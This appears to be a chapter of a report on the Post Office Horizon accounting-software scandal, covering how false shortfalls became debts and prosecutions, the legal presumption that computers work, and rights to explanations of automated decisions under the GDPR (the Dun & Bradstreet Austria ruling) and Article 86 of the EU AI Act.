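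## Debts reported by a computer: the Post Office Horizon scandal and the right to reasons

Horizon, the computer system behind Britain's Post Office scandal, was accounting software, not AI. It recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. When the till held less, the Post Office told the person running the branch to pay the difference. The Post Office held thousands of people responsible for shortfalls they could not explain, on the grounds that the computer was right. Unlike Allan Brooks, who could have closed ChatGPT at any time, these people risked losing their livelihoods if they refused to pay, and some went to prison.

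The Post Office is a state-owned company with more than 11,000 branches. Postmasters, who are mostly self-employed, run branches under contract, often inside a village shop. Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu, began to reach branches in about September 1999, and postmasters had to use it.

### How a shortfall became a debt

Suppose a branch starts the month with £10,000 in cash. Customers pay in £3,000 and take out £2,000, so the branch should hold £11,000, and it does. But if the software records one £500 deposit twice, it calculates that the branch should hold £11,500 and reports a £500 shortfall, although no money is missing. A postmaster who "makes good" the loss adds £500 of their own money, and the Post Office ends up with £500 it was never owed.

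Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.3) “Common Issues”*, ruled on the contracts between the Post Office and some 550 people who had sued it. The High Court judge's account shows how a figure on a screen turned into a debt:

1. The postmaster counted the cash and stock, and Horizon showed a shortfall.
2. The Post Office assumed that the money was really missing and that the postmaster or an assistant had lost or taken it, unless the postmaster could prove otherwise.
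3. The postmaster could print some records in the branch, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held others that might have revealed the cause.
4. A postmaster who didn't pay could face deductions from their income, suspension, the loss of the contract or prosecution. In England and Wales, the Post Office brought prosecutions itself.

The standard contract made postmasters liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, and for any losses caused by their assistants. In its letters demanding payment, the Post Office told postmasters that they had to make good any losses, whatever the cause. Many could not have noticed the difference. Fraser found that when the Post Office appointed Alan Bates and Pamela Stubbs, two of the postmasters whose cases the court examined in detail, it had not given them the full contract.

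The Post Office justified its demands by saying that Horizon showed a shortfall. This reason was usually faithful, since Horizon did show one, but it could still be false because no money was missing, just as a navigation app can warn of traffic on an empty road. A driver soon sees the road, but a postmaster had no independent record of what the till should have held.

### Pamela Stubbs and the missing £9,033.79

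Stubbs helped her husband run a branch in the village of Barkham, Berkshire, for 12 years and took over when he died in 1999. An audit the year before had found a shortfall of £13.69 and a surplus of 21p.

Soon after the Post Office installed Horizon, the branch began to have power cuts, including 36 on one day, and about £1,000 went missing from its accounts. A Post Office employee who visited the branch told a superior that the trouble was "Horizon related" and had started only after the installation. Nobody told Stubbs, who paid the £1,000 and learned of the message only during the court case, nearly two decades later.

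The accounts then gave little trouble until late 2009, when Stubbs moved the branch into a temporary cabin during building work. In November, Horizon showed a shortfall of £388.88. The Post Office's telephone helpline said that some paperwork had probably gone missing in the move and that the problem would probably correct itself. Stubbs believed this and made up the shortfall.

The December shortfall was £2,584.65, and according to Stubbs, helpline staff said they could do nothing about it. In early January 2010 the shortfall was £9,033.79, although the branch had been closed for several days before Christmas and again over the holiday. Stubbs rang again and learned that a shortfall counted as disputed only if the postmaster formally declared a dispute, which nobody had mentioned before.

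The Post Office then wrote to demand the £9,033.79 within seven days. When Stubbs objected, it replied on 11 February that it was investigating and had put its request on hold. Four days later it demanded £17,670.65, which included the same £9,033.79.

The investigation seems to have consisted of asking Fujitsu, whose support staff said the branch had no software issues and concluded that the cause must be user error. An internal Post Office message noted that Stubbs blamed Horizon but had "no evidence to support this". Stubbs had repeatedly asked to compare the branch's records with those held by Fujitsu and the Post Office, which was the obvious way to look for such evidence.

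Stubbs resigned in May after being told that the Post Office would not otherwise market the branch to a successor. An auditor who came to watch the transactions saw a £190 shortfall appear during the first morning and could not explain it either. On 8 June, the Post Office suspended Stubbs and locked her out. At the time of the trial, it was still claiming more than £30,000 from her, about a year of her pay.

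Fraser called Stubbs a careful and honest witness and said that the Post Office had not carried out an investigation in any normal sense of the word. He did not decide what caused the shortfalls, because the court left the reliability of Horizon to a second trial. But he pointed out that the large discrepancies in more than 20 years coincided with the electrical trouble and the move to the cabin, which is hard to explain by a postmaster's carelessness or dishonesty.

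### "The only one"

Many postmasters say the Post Office told them nobody else was having such problems. The fullest evidence is in the first volume of the final report by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams. It describes the case of Martin Griffiths, a postmaster in Ellesmere Port whose shortfalls began to grow around 2009. His family says the helpline made him feel he was the only person affected, and the report says many other postmasters made the same complaint.

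Such a claim matters because other people's experience is good evidence about shared software. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a postmaster thinks at first that a software fault and a mistake in the branch are equally likely. The chance that other branches are having trouble too is 90% if the software is at fault and 20% if it isn't. If the postmaster hears that others have the same problem, they should become 82% sure that the software is to blame (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2)). If they hear that nobody does, they should be only 11% sure (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8)). Being falsely told that nobody else has the problem could therefore lead a sensible person to suspect themselves or their staff.

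The claim was false. Postmasters had complained about Horizon almost as soon as it was introduced. In March 2002, the Post Office wrote to Bates that it had needed time to find a consistent approach "for all such cases". Fraser inferred from this that there were other cases. A helpline worker who had handled only a few of the calls may still have believed the claim.

Maureen McKelvey, who ran a branch near Omagh in Northern Ireland, had shortfalls most weeks and reported each one. She told the inquiry that Post Office staff said she was the only person with problems, and that she "didn't believe them for one minute". The Post Office still ended her contract in 2002, and the authorities prosecuted her for theft. A jury acquitted her four years later, after she proved that she had been away from the branch during one of the alleged thefts.

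Griffiths seems to have been affected more deeply. By the time his sister told him about other postmasters with unexplained shortfalls, he was too depressed to respond. Before he took his own life in 2013, he and his family had paid the Post Office very large sums, including about £62,000 from his parents' savings.

The inquiry did not test these accounts. The Post Office did not challenge the witnesses who described how the scandal had affected them, and the volume makes no findings about exactly what happened in each case. Still, so many postmasters reported being told the same thing that a few misunderstood calls are unlikely to explain it.

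### What the inquiry found

The volume, published in July 2025, finds that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the launch that Horizon could show losses and gains that did not exist. Senior and junior Post Office employees also knew this, or should have known. Yet until the first version of Horizon was replaced in 2010, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Its replacement also produced false losses, and employees of both companies knew that it did.

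Automation bias therefore cannot explain the whole scandal. It may be why staff took Fujitsu's word over Stubbs's 20-year record, but people who knew that Horizon's figures could be false were not merely biased.

Williams estimates that courts across the UK convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. Another 50 to 60 people were prosecuted but not convicted. The Post Office suspended thousands of postmasters over apparent shortfalls but never prosecuted most of them. Families attribute 13 suicides to the scandal. The inquiry could not establish a connection but considers one a real possibility.

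In mid-2025, about 10,000 people had eligible claims under the compensation schemes. The largest scheme, for postmasters with shortfalls, had received 12,463 eligible claims by the time it closed on 31 January 2026, according to the Post Office's *Over 12,400 eligible Horizon Shortfall Scheme claims received before scheme closure* (2026). The Post Office was still processing many late applications and expected the total to rise. Some claims may not reflect a software fault, since postmasters and their staff also made mistakes. By 30 September 2026, the Horizon schemes had together paid about £1.73 billion to over 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

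Five further volumes are due to set out the evidence for the findings about who knew what. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) reported that they were highly unlikely to appear before September 2026. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, wrote in July that they were still some months away, partly because everyone criticised in them must have a chance to respond. They had still not appeared when the police next gave an update on their criminal investigation. Rowe, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, reports that the police had interviewed 12 people under caution and would not set out a timetable until the inquiry had finished.

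### Paying without believing

Postmasters who paid what the Post Office demanded did not necessarily believe its figures. Stubbs paid £388.88 because the helpline's explanation seemed plausible. Susan Hazzleton, a postmistress in Essex, reluctantly agreed to pay £4,300 but says she did so only on condition that the Post Office investigate the cause of the shortfall. Fraser notes that some postmasters paid out of their own pockets without accepting that anything was wrong with their accounts.

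Deirdre Connolly, who ran a branch in Killeter in Northern Ireland, told the inquiry that in 2010 an auditor's screen showed a shortfall of £16,592. She had no chance to see the calculations or go into the branch to check. At a later meeting, she says, the Post Office accused her of stealing the money and giving it to paramilitaries. She and her husband borrowed about £14,000 from their families and paid, which she compared to having money extorted from her.

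A recommendation in the earlier model of an online shop works by changing what the user believes about a product, whereas a threat works by changing the cost of refusing. Suppose the Post Office demands £2,000 from a postmaster who earns £30,000 a year from the branch, and refusing carries a 20% chance of losing a year's income. Refusing then costs £6,000 on average, so paying is cheaper even for someone who is certain that the £2,000 was never missing. With these amounts, paying is cheaper whenever that chance is above about 7%.

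Disputing a debt in court could cost far more than the debt itself. In 2007, the Post Office won a judgment for £25,858.95 against the postmaster Lee Castleton, who also had to pay £270,995.78 towards its legal costs. With interest, the total came to more than £309,000.

From 2000, Bates refused to pay, telling the Post Office that he would accept no liability for Horizon's figures until he could examine the data behind them. It pursued him for more than a year for £1,041.86, then wrote off the sum without explaining how the shortfall had arisen. Fraser was satisfied that it would not have written off the sum if Bates had paid. Bates also refused to cover later shortfalls, and in 2003 the Post Office ended his contract. He then led the campaign that brought the case to court.

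Payments also hid the problem. Once a postmaster covered a shortfall, the accounts balanced and the Post Office had less reason to look for a fault. When Stubbs paid the £1,000 that followed the power cuts, the employee's warning about Horizon had no effect. An institution that judged the software by the number of unpaid shortfalls would have rated it more highly each time someone gave in and paid.

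### Guilty pleas

Pleading guilty could also be a form of compliance. Prosecutors often charged postmasters with both theft and false accounting, which can mean signing accounts one knows are wrong. According to the inquiry, a theft conviction would probably have led to immediate imprisonment, while admitting false accounting would more likely have led to a suspended or community sentence. A lawyer could therefore reasonably advise an innocent client to consider admitting the lesser offence.

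Kamran Ashraf and his wife, Siema Kamran, ran a branch in London where an audit in 2003 found about £25,000 missing. She says a solicitor advised them that one of them should plead guilty and could expect only "a slap on the wrist". Ashraf insisted on taking the blame, at least partly because his wife was pregnant, and pleaded guilty although he did not believe that either of them had stolen anything. He received a nine-month prison sentence. A court quashed his conviction in 2020.

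Refusing to plead guilty was also dangerous. Janine Powell, a postmistress in Devon, turned down a chance to admit false accounting because she did not believe she had done anything wrong. A jury convicted her of theft, and she received an 18-month prison sentence. Her conviction stood until 2021.

### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, a rule set out in the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). A defendant who disputes a computer record must therefore point to some sign of a fault before the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable.

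Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section. It considered the requirement impractical for complex systems and argued that most computer errors are either obvious or caused by someone entering wrong data. The repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was installing Horizon.

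Horizon's errors were often obvious to postmasters, who could see that the figures made no sense but could not prove why. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that might have shown a fault. Defendants had a good claim to this evidence only if they challenged the software, which they could not do without evidence. Stubbs had faced the same problem outside court, when the Post Office dismissed her complaint for lack of evidence that only it and Fujitsu could supply.

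A system that nearly always works can still often be wrong in the cases that reach court. Suppose 11,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software creates a large false shortfall in one balance in 10,000. Over a year, that makes about 13 false shortfalls in 132,000 balances. If theft causes the same number of large shortfalls, then half of all large shortfalls are false, even though the software is right 99.99% of the time. A court that hears only that the system is reliable could easily convict people whose shortfalls were false.

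In January 2025, the UK government asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. In its announcement, it blamed the wrongful convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence about Horizon, and said that no change to the presumption could stop people from misleading a court. It also accepted that a change could help defendants question computer evidence and make those who supply it do more to show it is sound.

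These two points are compatible. If the law had required proof that Horizon was reliable, the Post Office could still have concealed known faults. But it would have had to produce evidence that Horizon worked, and its witnesses would have had to answer questions about faults even if the defendant had not found one. Deciding which records such a rule should cover is harder. If prosecutors had to prove that every phone, till and camera was reliable, trials would become slower and more expensive, often over records that nobody seriously doubts.

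Probable Futures, a group of academics who responded to the government, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated. It points out that criminal justice now uses software to identify suspects from their faces or other physical features and to draft witness statements, and that some of these systems work with probabilities. Asking whether such software was working correctly may settle very little, because a face-matching program can run as designed and still pick out the wrong person. A court also needs to know how often the program does so with images like the one in the case.

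### A refused phone contract in Austria

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated CK as not creditworthy enough. CK asked the agency how it had reached this result, and the agency argued that it did not have to reveal its trade secrets. The information it did give suggested that CK's credit standing was good, so it can hardly have been a faithful account of how the agency reached the opposite result.

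The Court of Justice ruled that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it had "actually applied" to CK's personal data to reach the result. In this report's terms, the explanation must be faithful, so a plausible text that a language model writes afterwards, without access to how the score was produced, would not be enough.

The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation does not satisfy the rule, since most people could not use either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have altered the result. For example, an agency could say that an applicant would have passed if its files had not listed two unpaid bills. An applicant who had paid both would then know what to dispute.

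According to the court, that is the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people contest automated decisions and express their point of view, which they cannot do effectively without knowing the reasons for the decision.

A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The ruling does not allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret. CK might still see less than the judge. But somebody independent of the company would have examined the material, whereas Stubbs had only the word of the Post Office and Fujitsu.

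This right covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. A company can't necessarily avoid this obligation by having an employee send a refusal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

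Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. People can ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system in a decision about them to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits.

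Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 also applies when a human makes the final decision. The person sends the request to the organisation that used the system, such as a bank, not to the company that built it. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a person in CK's position would still rely mainly on the GDPR.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for the high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and seems to have kept its original date, but the amendment also postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. The right therefore has little or nothing to apply to until 2 December 2027, when people should expect to be able to use it.

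Neither right would clearly have helped the postmasters. The AI Act does not cover accounting software that only follows rules written by people, and the ruling in CK's case does not bind British courts. A demand from the Post Office also may well not count as a solely automated decision, although its staff relied heavily on Horizon's figures.

A general explanation of Horizon's logic would have helped postmasters little, because they already knew that it compared expected cash with actual cash. They needed to see the individual transactions behind the expected figure. In December 2000, Bates had a shortfall of more than £6,000. Using the records he could get, he traced about £5,000 of it to entries that Horizon had wrongly duplicated. The Post Office pursued him for the remaining £1,041.86, which he could not trace.
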